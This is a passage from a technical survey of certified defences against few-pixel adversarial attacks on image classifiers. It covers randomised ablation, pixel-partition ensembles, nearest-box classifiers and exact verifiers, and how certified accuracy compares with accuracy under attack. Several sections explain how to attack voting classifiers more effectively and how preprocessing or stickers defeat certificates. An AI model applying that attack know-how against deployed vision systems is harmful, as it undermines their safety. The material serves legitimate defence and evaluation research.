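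Ablation takes moderate computing time on small images. With 100,000 copies, Hammoudeh and Lowd needed 0.7 seconds per MNIST image and 5.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a consumer graphics card. A tester can easily certify a whole test set at that speed, but a system that has to answer many requests per second would have to use fewer copies for each one.

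## Certifying by splitting pixels among models or by boxes

Randomised ablation has to estimate a vote over about 10⁷³ possible copies of an MNIST image. Feature partition aggregation, which Hammoudeh and Lowd introduced in 2023, uses a vote small enough to count exactly. It divides the pixels among T submodels, so that no two see the same pixel, and returns the class with the most votes. A changed pixel affects the input of only one submodel, so it can change at most one vote.

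### Half the gap between the top two classes

Suppose 25 submodels classify an image, and 19 vote for class A, 4 for class B and 2 for other classes. The attacker's best option is to turn votes for A into votes for B, and each change cuts A's lead of 15 by two. After seven changes A still leads by 12 to 11, but an eighth puts B ahead, so the certificate covers seven pixels.

Ties matter only when the gap is even. If the votes were 19 to 5, seven changes would produce a 12–12 tie. Hammoudeh and Lowd break ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed order, so the certificate covers seven pixels if that class is A and six if it is B. With $v_A$ and $v_B$ votes for the top two classes, the certified number of pixels is

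$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{v_A - v_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where t is 1 if B would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The result is deterministic, and it is the best possible from the vote counts alone, because a submodel might switch its vote whenever any of its pixels changes. Even a unanimous vote of 25 submodels certifies only 12 pixels.

In the example, the two votes for other classes do nothing for A. A run-off makes use of them. The ensemble first finds the top two classes, then each submodel votes for whichever of the two it gives the higher score. If both remaining submodels prefer A to B, A wins the run-off by 21 to 4, and the gap of 17 gives a certificate for eight pixels. (The full rule also checks whether the attacker could more easily push A out of the top two or bring in a stronger rival.)

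### Which pixels each submodel sees

Any division of the pixels gives valid certificates, but some give much larger ones. The division that worked best on images assigns pixels to the submodels in turn, so with 25 submodels, the first gets pixels 1, 26, 51 and so on. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a set spread across the image contains more information than a compact block, and blocks did much worse than random sets. The number of submodels also has to suit the width of the image, because with 32 submodels, each would get only a single column of a CIFAR-10 image.

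Using 25 submodels with random sets of pixels gave a certified accuracy of 57.5% on MNIST at k = 8. Evenly spread sets raised this to 66.4%, and adding the run-off raised it to 71.5%. Ablation with 30 visible pixels, about as many as each submodel sees, reached 62.3% with the runner-up rule, which is better than splitting the pixels at random.

With the same number of visible pixels, ablation can also certify robustness to more changed pixels, up to 17 compared with 12 for the 25 submodels. At k = 12, ablation certified 36.5% of images and the submodels certified 20.3%. To certify robustness to more changed pixels, the designer has to use more submodels, each of which receives fewer pixels.

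### The cost in accuracy and computing time

The table shows this trade-off for ensembles that use the run-off. The rows with one model are ordinary networks of the same design.

| Dataset | Submodels | Pixels per submodel | Clean accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1,024 | 95.4% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | about 205 | 91.8% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | about 41 | 78.6% | 8 |
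| CIFAR-10 | 115 | about 9 | 62.4% | 13 |
| MNIST | 1 | 784 | 99.6% | 0 |
| MNIST | 5 | about 157 | 99.5% | 2 |
| MNIST | 25 | about 31 | 96.1% | 10 |
| MNIST | 60 | about 13 | 87.2% | 12 |

Ablation's best median is 10 pixels on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the submodels lead by less than the medians of 13 and 10 suggest. At k = 13, they certify 50.0% of test images, just enough for a median of 13, and the best ablation setting certifies 47.5%. On MNIST at k = 12, the lead is larger, 50.5% against 39.4%. Some of this lead may come from training, because Hammoudeh and Lowd used different networks for the two methods.

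If the designer can assume that the changed pixels form a single rectangle, specialised defences certify more images. One such defence, BagCert, certified 43.1% to 60.2% of CIFAR-10 images against 24-pixel rectangles, depending on the rectangle's shape. An ensemble of 180 submodels certified 41.6% against changes to any 24 pixels.

Certification is fast because it needs only one evaluation of each submodel. It took 0.007 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, 743 times as fast as ablation with 100,000 copies, and 0.003 seconds per MNIST image, 235 times as fast. With 10,000 copies, the number Levine and Feizi mostly used, these speedups would be about a tenth as large. The often-quoted figure of 3,000 times comes from a weather dataset with 128 table entries per example, where the submodels were decision trees.

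Training the 115 CIFAR-10 submodels took 17 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1.7 hours for an ablation network, although a designer with more hardware could train them in parallel. A deployed system also has to store all 115 networks and run them for every prediction, whereas an ordinary classifier runs only one.

### Certificates that cover changed training data

The certificates in earlier sections treat the trained network as fixed. An attacker who can alter the training images may be able to corrupt the network itself, which is called poisoning. Feature partition aggregation also covers this case, because each submodel trains only on its own pixels. Changing the pixel at one position in every training image still affects only one submodel.

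The budget then counts each position once, whether the attacker changes it in the training images, the test image or both. If the attacker changes four positions in the training images and five in the test image, and two positions are in both sets, the total is seven, so the certificate from the 19–4 vote still holds. At k = 25, the ensemble of 180 submodels certified 41.0% of CIFAR-10 test images. For each certified image, an attacker could change the same 25 positions in all 50,000 training images, 1.25 million pixels in total, without changing the prediction.

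This guarantee suits data in which each entry comes from a separate source, such as a network of sensors where the attacker controls a few. It is much weaker against an attacker who can change different positions in different images. For example, changing one pixel in each of eight training images, at eight different positions, exceeds a budget of seven. The guarantee also assumes that training is deterministic and that the attacker does not change the labels. To cover changed labels, Hammoudeh and Lowd propose dividing the labels among the submodels as well, so that a false label affects at most one vote.

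An older method by Levine and Feizi divides the training images among the submodels instead of the pixels. Its certificates cover arbitrary changes to a few training images, but no changes to the test image. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), such ensembles can require thousands of models and thousands of times as much data as a single classifier. Dividing the pixels does not require more data, since every submodel is trained on part of every image.

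*MIBP-Cert* (2024) describes computing bounds on a model's parameters during training as an alternative to ensembles. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, object that the bounds from one such method are so loose that they become useless within a few training steps.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead improve the voting certificate by dropping the assumption that a single false label can change a submodel's vote. Suppose three submodels all vote for A, and changing their votes would take one, four and six false labels. The ordinary rule certifies robustness to one false label. But an attacker has to change two votes, which takes at least 1 + 4 = 5 false labels, so the certificate can cover four. On CIFAR-10, this approach with 10 submodels certified up to 26.5% more false labels in the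 median than the ordinary rule with 1,000. The main tests used idealised networks of infinite width, for which they can compute the required number of false labels exactly.

A similar calculation should be possible for pixels if a verifier can establish how many changed pixels each submodel withstands, but it would cover only changes to the test image. *AGNNCert* (2025) extends voting to graphs by dividing a graph's edges among several subgraphs and taking a vote over the predictions for each.

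### When a robust classifier can exist

Neither kind of voting uses information about how real images are distributed. Pal and colleagues instead build on their theorem that robustness to few-pixel changes requires at least one class to be localised, meaning that nearly all of its images lie in a small part of the space of possible images.

Suppose a classifier errs on at most a share δ of images when an attacker may change k of their d pixels. The exact statement is that for at least one class there is a region S that contains at least 1 − δ of the class and has volume

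$$\text{vol}(S) \le \frac{1}{1 - \text{vol}(A)}\; e^{-k^2/d},$$

where A is the set of all inputs that receive this class's label and the whole space has volume 1. For S, the proof takes the images that keep this label under every k-pixel change. Robustness ensures that S contains nearly all of the class. Every image in S is also more than k pixels from any image outside A, and Talagrand's theorem, applied to uniformly random images, limits the volume of such a set.

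At the budgets that current methods certify, this condition is very weak. For an MNIST image and k = 13, the exponential factor is 0.81. If A fills a tenth of the space, the theorem requires only that S fill at most 90% of it. The condition becomes strict at much larger budgets, and at k = 100 the factor is about three millionths.

The bound also becomes uninformative if A fills almost the whole space. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), gives the example of a dataset of 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that always answers "dog" has an error rate of 5% under any attack, whether or not the images are localised.

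Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because the regions for different classes may overlap or lie close together. Pal and colleagues prove that a classifier with error at most δ + γ under k-pixel changes exists if each class has a region containing at least a share 1 − δ of its images, and at most a share γ of the class's images lie within 2k pixels of another class's region.

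It gives an image the label of a region if the image is within k pixels of that region and of no other. If an original image lies inside its own region and more than 2k pixels from all others, then after k pixels change it is still within k pixels of its own region and more than k from the rest, so the label is correct. This argument depends only on the separation between the regions, not on their volumes.

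Recent measurements also suggest that localisation by itself explains little about trained networks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced high-resolution images to several smaller sizes. Classes were more localised at higher resolutions, yet attacks limited by L2 distance needed less distortion to succeed. They did not test few-pixel attacks.

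### Classifying by the nearest box

Finding the true region for each class is impractical, so Pal and colleagues approximate the regions with boxes. Each box has a class label and specifies an allowed range for every pixel. An image's distance to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, which is how many an attacker must change to move the image into the box. For example, if a box allows 0 to 0.2 for the first pixel and 0.7 to 1 for the second, the image (0.5, 0.9) is at distance 1. Their classifier, Box-NN, returns the label of the nearest box.

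The certificate again depends on half a gap. Let $D_1$ be the distance to the nearest box and $D_2$ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Changing one pixel can increase the first distance by at most 1 and reduce the second by at most 1, so the label cannot change as long as

$$k < \frac{D_2 - D_1}{2}.$$

If the distances are 30 and 57, the certificate covers 13 pixels. If they are 30 and 56, it covers only 12, because 13 changes could produce a tie. Computing the certificate takes no more work than classifying the image, since both need the distance to every box.

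Good boxes are harder to learn because the distances are whole numbers, so a small adjustment to a box usually leaves them unchanged and provides no gradient. During training, Pal and colleagues therefore measure how far each pixel is outside its range. They start with boxes centred on randomly chosen training images, with each range extending 0.1 either way, and adjust them to increase the certificates. Using approximate distances in training cannot make a certificate invalid, because the final classifier uses the exact counts.

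Box-NN's median certificate is 13 pixels on MNIST, compared with 12 for the best ensemble of submodels and 10 for ablation. On Fashion-MNIST it is 22, compared with 16 for ablation with the leader-only rule, the only other method tested there. Box-NN's medians may be one pixel too high, because the theorem requires k to be strictly less than half the gap, while the paper's formula for certified accuracy also counts cases where the two are equal. If the results follow that formula, the lead over the best MNIST ensemble could disappear.

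For small k, Box-NN certifies fewer images than the voting methods at their more accurate settings. It does not use a neural network, so it lacks a network's ability to recognise a shape wherever it appears. A box compares each pixel with a fixed range, so moving an object slightly can put many pixels outside their ranges. This probably matters less for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the objects are centred on a plain background, than for photographs. Pal and colleagues report results only for these two datasets and say that the boxes are harder to learn on more complicated ones.

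## Comparing certified and attacked accuracy

Suppose a tester runs attacks and a verifier on the same model, with the same test images and the same budget. Accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy is then the share of images for which the tester has neither a successful attack nor a proof. Two kinds of failure add up to this gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{vulnerable images the attack missed} + \text{robust images the verifier missed}.$$

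If the two figures come from different models, or from tests that count changes differently, their difference no longer measures either kind of failure.

### The gap at one pixel, where the truth is known

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured how much a loose bound contributes to the gap between certified and attacked accuracy. For each of eight networks, they used the exact verifier Calzone to find which correctly classified images among the first 100 test images withstand every one-pixel change. They then tried to prove these images robust with a single pass of linear bounds over the whole image, using the top-k rule, which counts only the k most damaging changes.

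| Dataset | Network | Correctly classified | Truly robust | Proved by the top-k bound | Robust but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6×200 PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 | 3 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 36 | 59 |
| MNIST | ConvSmallPGD | 94 | 93 | 57 | 36 |
| MNIST | ConvMedPGD | 99 | 94 | 43 | 51 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvSmallPGD | 83 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvMedPGD | 86 | 83 | 0 | 83 |
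| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmallPGD | 70 | 61 | 0 | 61 |

Used without an attack, this bound would leave 496 of the 726 correctly classified images undecided. Of these, 462 (93%) are robust but the bound is too loose to certify them, and the other 34 are vulnerable.

A loose bound can also rank networks wrongly. ConvSmallPGD has the same design as ConvSmall, but its developers trained it against attacks. On MNIST, ConvSmallPGD is robust to one-pixel changes on 93 images and ConvSmall on 95, but the bound proves robustness on 57 images for ConvSmallPGD and 36 for ConvSmall. The training therefore mainly made the network easier to verify, although the bound alone would suggest that it made the network much harder to fool. The bound is just as misleading for ConvBig, where it proves robustness on no images even though ConvBig withstands one-pixel changes on as many images as ConvMedPGD.

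Certificates based on votes are loose too. Lee and colleagues tried every two-pixel change to black-and-white digits and found that their certificate missed about 15 percentage points of true robustness.

When an exact verifier misses a proof, it has usually run out of time. Deng and colleagues ran attacks first, then used the verifier on the images that survived. It left only 2 of 954 undecided at k = 3, but 279 of 646 at k = 6.

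### Attacks that agree with each other and are all too weak

A weak attack matters more at larger budgets, where more images are vulnerable. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows how misleading the result can be on sAT, a CIFAR-10 network trained against few-pixel attacks. At k = 20, five attacks gave nearly the same answer:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| σ-zero | 78.4% |
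| PGD₀ | 75.7% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 75.4% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 75.0% |
| GreedyPixel | 73.5% |
| Sparse-RS (random search) | 35.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and GRS together | 31.9% |

GreedyPixel sets pixels one at a time, in an order based on the gradient at the original image. The other four attacks above Sparse-RS also use the gradient to choose pixels, and it is a poor guide for all of them on this network. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the true robust accuracy is near 75%. Robust accuracy is still 73.6% when an image counts as broken if either variant of sparse-PGD breaks it.

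True robust accuracy is at most 31.9%, so a verifier that certified 30% of the images would understate it by less than 2 points. A tester who had run only gradient attacks would see a gap of more than 40 points between certified and attacked accuracy, and might well blame the verifier.

### Making the measurements comparable

If both measurements use the same test images, the tester can compare results image by image. No image should have both a valid certificate for k pixels and a successful attack with k pixels. With a deterministic verifier, a single contradiction shows an error in the verifier or the tester's setup. This error may not be visible in the overall percentages, because certified accuracy may still be well below accuracy under attack. With probabilistic certificates, a few contradictions may be due to chance. If each certificate has up to a 5% chance of failing, as many as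 50 of 1,000 could be wrong on average. A failure rate of 0.1% reduces that to one, which makes the check much more useful.

Separate test sets also add sampling error. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±4.4 points with 500 images and ±1 point with 10,000. Sampling error alone may therefore explain a 3-point gap between results on different samples of 500.

When results are numbers of pixels instead of accuracies, a certificate and an attack that differ by one pixel leave no gap. If the largest certificate for an image covers 8 pixels and the smallest successful attack changes 9, the safe radius is exactly 8. Comparing a median with a mean can also mislead, because a few very robust images can raise the mean without affecting the median. Levine and Feizi make this kind of comparison to support their choice of attack, which has a median of 9 pixels on an ordinary MNIST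 network, while the other attack has a mean of 8.5.

In the σ-zero result above, an image counts as broken only if at most 20 whole pixels differ. The result is therefore measured in the right unit, pixels, even though the attack minimises the number of changed colour values.

If a classifier can abstain, its certified and attacked accuracy need to treat abstentions the same way, because a standard ablation certificate does not rule out abstention. The tester can either count only wrong labels as successful attacks or require stricter certificates that rule out abstention.

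### Attacking a voting classifier

Levine and Feizi attacked their own certified MNIST classifier, which shows the network 45 pixels at a time. They used the Pointwise attack by Schott and colleagues, which needs only the classifier's label for each image it tries. The attack adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores pixels one by one as long as the label stays wrong. They kept the best of 10 restarts for each image. Labeling each altered image required a vote among 10,000 ablated copies, which took so much computation that they tested only 275 images.

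The table compares the result with results that Schott and colleagues had published for the same attack on other MNIST classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Median pixels changed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against L∞ attacks | 98.8% | 4 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 10 |
| Convolutional network on black-and-white images | 98.5% | 11 |
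| Schott and colleagues' defence | 99.0% | 16.5 |
| The same defence on black-and-white images | 99.0% | 22 |
| Ablation, 45 pixels shown | 96.7% | 31 |

The median certificate for the ablation classifier is only 8 pixels. A better network could not close much of the gap between certified and attacked robustness, because no certificate at this setting can exceed 11 pixels. Closing the rest would require a stronger attack or a proof that uses more information than the vote shares.

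Counting abstentions as successes probably changes the median only a little. With 10,000 votes split between two labels, the classifier abstains when the leading label has less than about 51% of the votes, so an attack that causes an abstention is usually close to changing the label.

The attack is more open to doubt. Levine and Feizi chose it over gradient attacks because counting votes gives the classifier no useful gradient, and because they wanted to compare their results directly with those of Schott and colleagues. They mention a gradient method for classifiers that vote over noisy copies in the L2 setting, but they did not adapt it. The median of 31 is therefore a valid upper limit for these 275 images, but weak evidence that the classifier withstands anything close to 30 changes.

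Newer searches accept a change only if it lowers the margin, and sampling noise can hide that drop. If each copy shows 45 of the 784 pixels, a given pixel appears in about 574 of 10,000 copies. If changing that pixel flips 5% of those copies' votes, the leading class loses about 29 votes. But when the leading class's share is near one half, its vote count typically differs by about 70 between two independent samples of 10,000 copies, so the search would accept or reject such changes almost at random.

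Using the same random choices of visible pixels before and after the change removes most of this noise. Only the 574 copies that show the pixel can then differ, and the loss of 29 votes has a standard deviation of about 5. This also saves computation, because swapping one changed pixel for another affects only about 1,100 copies. The attacker should confirm any success on new copies, since a long search can find a change that succeeds only by chance on the copies it used.

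Running a modern attack would be feasible. Based on the certification times in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, 10,000 steps with 10,000 copies each would take about 11 minutes per MNIST image on one consumer graphics card, or about two days for 275 images. Reusing copies would shorten this considerably. The 18 main tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* do not include a voting classifier, so they do not show how well its attack would work against one.

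Ensembles that divide the pixels among submodels are even easier to test, because each submodel can be attacked separately. With 115 submodels on CIFAR-10, each sees about nine pixels. Trying eight extreme colours for each pixel takes 72 evaluations per submodel, or about half a second for the whole ensemble at Hammoudeh and Lowd's measured speed. This shows which submodels switch from the leading class to the runner-up when one pixel changes. If enough switch to overturn the vote, the attack needs exactly one pixel more than the certificate covers, and the certificate is tight for that image. If too few switch, a tester can search the remaining submodels for two- or three-pixel changes that work and combine those that need the fewest pixels.

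### Published results on CIFAR-10

The next table pairs leading certified results with the highest accuracies under attack from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which counts whole pixels. For its networks, an image counts as broken if any of the main attacks broke it. Both figures describe the same model only in the row for k = 1. The exact verifier decided every image in that case, so no attack could lower the accuracy further.

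| k | Certified accuracy | Certified classifier | Accuracy under attack | Attacked network | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | ConvSmallPGD, exact verifier | 61% | ConvSmallPGD | yes |
| 3 | 69.0% | ablation, runner-up rule | 19.1% | standard | **no** |
| 5 | 63.6% | ablation, runner-up rule | 70.5% | sAT | **no** |
| 10 | 51.2% | 115 submodels | 56.4% | sAT | **no** |
| 15 | at least 41.6% | 180 submodels | 43.6% | sAT | **no** |
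| 20 | at least 41.6% | 180 submodels | 31.9% | sAT | **no** |
| 20 | at least 41.6% | 180 submodels | 56.3% | sTRADES | **no** |
| 30 | 29.1% | 115 submodels | 16.7% | sAT | **no** |

The 41.6% is Hammoudeh and Lowd's result for changes to 24 pixels, and it also holds for changes to fewer pixels. Their figures for 115 submodels use a simple vote, and a run-off would probably raise them by a few percentage points.

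The ensemble and sAT are unrelated models, so the difference of about 5 points at k = 10 does not show that the certificates are nearly tight. We can still conclude that model A is more robust than model B at a given budget if A's certified accuracy is higher than B's accuracy under attack, even without knowing either model's true robust accuracy.

By this test, the ensembles are more robust than sAT at k = 20 and k = 30, where the differences of about 10 and 12 points are far larger than the sampling error. At k = 5, 10 and 15, the comparison is undecided because the certified accuracy is lower than the attacked accuracy. The comparison with sTRADES at k = 20 is also undecided, even though confining the changes to two small squares reduces that network's accuracy to 46.7%.

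The same reasoning applies to networks trained for other distances. At k = 10, a network trained against L2 attacks still classifies 29.1% of images correctly under the attacks, and one trained against L∞ attacks classifies 20.8% correctly. Both figures are well below the 51.2% that the ensemble certifies.

This robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. An ensemble of about 180 submodels classifies roughly 57% of them correctly, compared with 84.5% for sAT. If few-pixel attacks are rare, sAT may still make fewer errors overall.

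### Reporting both figures

A tester can report the two accuracies as follows.

1. **Define one classifier.** Include every part that affects its answer, such as the number of ablated copies, the rule for abstaining and the method for breaking ties. Attack this classifier, not the network inside it.
2. **Fix the test images and budgets.** Use the same images, colour range and unit for both measurements.
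3. **Run the attacks first.** Take the union of several kinds, and save every successful altered image.
4. **Run the verifier on the images that survive.** Run it on a sample of the broken images as well. A certificate for any of these at the same budget reveals an error, or a chance failure if the certificates are probabilistic.
5. **Report four counts for each budget:** misclassified, broken, certified and undecided. List abstentions on clean images separately within the first count.
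6. **Examine the undecided images.** Give them longer attacks and a tighter verifier, and report how many each one settles.
7. **State the limits of the test.** List the attacks, their numbers of steps and restarts, the verifier's time limit and the failure probability of any probabilistic certificate.

Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 40 are misclassified, 160 are broken by the attack, 620 are certified and 180 are undecided. Certified accuracy is 62%, and accuracy under attack is 80%.

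An exact verifier may be too slow for all 180 undecided images but fast enough for a random sample of 30. If it proves 24 of these robust, an exact binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that at least 64% of the undecided images are robust. True robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is then at least about 73.5%. The tester should report this estimate separately from certified accuracy, because most of the additional images have not been individually certified.

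### Choosing a certification method

For a fixed network with a few thousand neurons and images of about 1,000 pixels, an exact verifier is usually the best choice. It certifies the network without changing it, and its result does not depend on how loose a single bound is. The verifier CoVerD works with any classifier that an ordinary box verifier can analyse.

The main limit is the pixel budget, k. For robust images on the MNIST network ConvSmallPGD, *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* reports that CoVerD called its fast verifier an average of about 10,000 times at k = 3, 172,000 at k = 4, 1.7 million at k = 5 and 5.9 million at k = 6. These averages leave out images that reached the time limit, so the real growth is probably steeper. Vulnerable images needed only about 29,000 calls at k = 6, because CoVerD stops at the first successful attack.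 CoVerD ran on eight high-end GPUs, so a tester with one GPU would likely need to use a smaller k or fewer images.

None of the methods described here gives useful certificates for several arbitrary pixel changes to a large network that cannot be modified. For greyscale images at k = 1, a tester can check any architecture by trying, for each pixel, every value it can store. A tester can also use Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bounds to prove that changing any k pixels within a chosen part of the image does not alter the label, although the bounds may be too loose on a deep network.

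A tester can place the network inside an ablation vote without retraining it, and the certificates would be valid for the resulting classifier. However, a network that was not trained on mostly hidden images will probably classify them poorly, so few images would get a certificate. In most cases the tester should report accuracy under attack and state that no certificate is available.

If the classifier can be retrained, the designer should choose the pixel budget k before the method, because the better method depends on k. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's CIFAR-10 results, an ensemble of 25 submodels certifies 76.1% of images at k = 1, 67.6% at k = 4, 53.0% at k = 8 and 25.0% at k = 12. An ensemble of 115 submodels certifies 61.2% at k = 1, 51.2% at k = 10 and 40.0% at k = 20. The larger ensemble seems to become the better choice at around eight pixels.

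For one or two pixels on simple images, a small ordinary network with an exact verifier may be better than a voting ensemble. On MNIST at k = 1, the 6×200 PGD network is provably robust on 97 of 100 images, while the ensemble of 25 submodels certifies 94.1%. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble does better, certifying 76.1% compared with 61 of 100 images for ConvSmallPGD. ConvSmallPGD classifies only 70 of the 100 unaltered images correctly, so even a perfect verifier could not certify more than 70.

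Ablation needs only one network, so it is more practical when training many submodels would take too long, as on ImageNet. However, each prediction requires thousands of evaluations. For simple, well-centred greyscale images, the nearest-box classifier gives large certificates with little computation, but results exist only for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

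## What a certificate establishes for a classifier in use

A complete certificate for one image might read as follows.

> Program C, version 2.1, running in 32-bit arithmetic on a named type of processor, labels the 28 × 28 image x "7". It gives the same label to every image that differs from x in at most four pixels, whatever values from 0 to 1 those pixels take.

For a test set, the statement might be:

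Of 1,000 images drawn at random from one post office's scans, C labels 620 correctly with a four-pixel certificate. With 95% confidence, the same is true of at least 58% of all of that office's scans.

If the certificates are probabilistic, both statements must also include the failure probability. Each condition in these statements can fail once the classifier is in use.

### From the camera to the network

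The four pixels in the example are in the image that the network receives. If an attacker alters the raw picture instead, the software that processes it before it reaches the network can turn one changed pixel into many.

JPEG compression divides a greyscale picture into squares of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each square as a weighted sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, and rounds the weights. None of the patterns is zero at any pixel, so changing one pixel shifts all 64 weights before rounding. Each weight that rounds to a new value affects the whole square, so changing one pixel can change all 64. Colour changes can spread further, because JPEG files often store colour at half the resolution, and one colour weight then affects 16 × 16 pixels.

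Enlarging a picture also spreads changes. If bilinear interpolation, which mixes neighbouring pixels, doubles the width and height, each original pixel influences a 4 × 4 area. Shrinking can help the defender. If each new pixel is the average of a separate 10 × 10 area, changing one raw pixel alters only one network input, by at most 1% of the range of pixel values. Subtracting a picture's average brightness is the worst case, because changing one pixel then alters every input.

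If changing one raw pixel can change at most r of the network's input pixels, a certificate for K input pixels covers changes to K/r raw pixels, rounded down. For greyscale JPEG, r is 64, so even the largest median certificate that Levine and Feizi found on ImageNet, 63 pixels, is too small to cover a change to one raw pixel.

A tester can avoid this loss by certifying the whole processing chain. The proof for randomised ablation depends only on the votes, so everything after the hiding step can count as part of the network. If the system hides pixels in the raw picture and resizes it afterwards, the certificate applies to changes in raw pixels. The same is true if each submodel receives its own share of the raw pixels. An exact verifier can treat resizing as one more linear layer, but JPEG's rounding is harder to encode. None of this is possible if the camera outputs only compressed files.

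### Certifying images as they arrive

Each new image needs its own certificate, because a test-set result does not certify images outside the test set. For the nearest-box classifier and the submodels, certifying an image takes hardly longer than classifying it. Ablation with 10,000 copies takes about half a second per CIFAR-10 image. Exact verifiers can take minutes or hours and may time out, so they suit testing better than live use.

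Ruan and colleagues also propose a real-time version of their grid search that samples randomly instead of searching exhaustively. It can find an attack in about 0.1 seconds but cannot provide a certificate.

An image may already have been attacked when it reaches the classifier, but a certificate for it is still useful. If the attacker changed at most k pixels, the original is within L0 distance k of the altered image. A k-pixel certificate for the altered image therefore proves that the classifier would have given the original the same label.

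The attacker may still be able to prevent the system from issuing a certificate large enough to cover the attack. Suppose 25 submodels vote 19 to 4 for the correct label, which certifies seven pixels. After three pixels are changed, the vote is at worst 16 to 7, which still certifies four pixels, but after four are changed it can be 15 to 8, which certifies only three. The system is therefore guaranteed to issue a large enough certificate on the attacked image only if the attacker changes at most three pixels, even though the clean image is certified for seven.

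The loss is even larger for ablation. The attack can lower the winning share by Δ, and the remaining share must still exceed ½ + Δ, so the clean image needs a share above ½ + 2Δ. For an MNIST image with 45 visible pixels, even a unanimous vote meets this condition only up to k = 4, compared with the ordinary limit of 11.

Some defences can never certify a successfully attacked image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this for defences against patches, which are attacks confined to one small area. These defences classify copies of an image with different parts masked. When the true label is unknown, the usual certificate requires every masked copy to get the same label as the unmasked image. But if a patch has fooled the network, the copy with the patch masked gets the original label, so the labels differ.

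Zhou and colleagues tested one such defence, *PatchCURE* (2023), on ImageNet pictures resized to 224 × 224, with patches of 32 × 32 pixels. It certified 53.4% of clean images. On 500 attacked images, it returned the correct label for 62.2% but certified none of the 500. Their own method, MRCert, which applies up to four masks at once, labelled fewer attacked images correctly (49.0%) but certified 24.8%. It certified 39.5% of clean images, and for 15.6% it could guarantee in advance that every patched version would also receive a certificate. Certifying the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

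### Stickers and patches

Ruan and colleagues hypothesise that the number of changed pixels is a good proxy for physical attacks such as a sticker on a street sign. A certificate for k pixels covers any sticker that changes at most k pixels and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Whether current certificates allow for enough changed pixels to cover a sticker depends on the image resolution.

On a 32 × 32 picture, a 5 × 5 sticker covers 25 pixels. Exact verifiers have certified images against changes to at most six pixels, but Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble of 180 submodels certifies 41.0% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to any 25. On a 224 × 224 picture, a sticker covering 2% of the area changes about 1,000 pixels. Ablation could certify against that many changes only if each copy showed at most about 34 of the 50,176 pixels, which is probably too few to recognise most objects. The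 same sticker also covers about four times as many pixels when the camera is half as far away.

Few-pixel certificates are an inefficient defence against stickers because they also cover scattered changes. A 32 × 32 image has about 10⁵⁰ sets of 25 pixels, but a 5 × 5 square fits in only 784 positions. PatchCleanser, a masking defence from 2022, takes advantage of this smaller number by using 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels for a 5 × 5 patch, placed so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is.

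1. Classify the picture once with each mask. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, look at each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Add every possible second mask in turn, and return the first mask's label if it never changes.
3. If no such label survives, return the most common one.

The certificate requires the network to label the clean picture correctly under all 666 choices of one or two masks. In an attacked picture, some mask M hides the patch, so the network gives the correct label under M, whatever second mask is added. A correct label in the minority therefore always passes step 2. If another mask produces a wrong label, adding M corrects it, so the wrong label always fails step 2.

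*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to 43 classes of German road signs. With normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of images. A mask over the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training on masked images raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for a larger one. The larger network takes 128 × 128 images, in which the patch covers 400 pixels. That is far more pixels than current methods can certify when the changed pixels can be anywhere in the image.

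The larger network with the defence had an accuracy of 85.7% under patch attacks. But Saxena and colleagues designed the patches to fool the network without its defence, so a stronger attack might bring the accuracy closer to 60.0%. They also added the patches digitally instead of photographing real stickers.

Images other than road signs can also be certified against larger patches. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025).

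### Small changes to the rest of the picture

The sticker hypothesis also requires the rest of the picture to stay the same. Ordinary camera noise does not violate this, because the comparison is with the picture the camera would have taken at the same moment without the sticker. But a bright sticker can change the automatic exposure, and even a slight change in exposure alters almost every pixel. The new picture then lies far outside the L0 ball, and a patch certificate does not cover it either.

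Raising every pixel by one brightness level changes every ablated copy and the input to every submodel, so a certificate based only on vote counts gives no guarantee against it. An exact verifier could cover such changes by letting the pixels in a block take any value while all others vary by one level. The set of allowed images for each block would still be a box, which ordinary verifiers can handle, but the bounds would be looser and the cases they leave unsettled would be harder for the solver.

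### When the certified label is wrong

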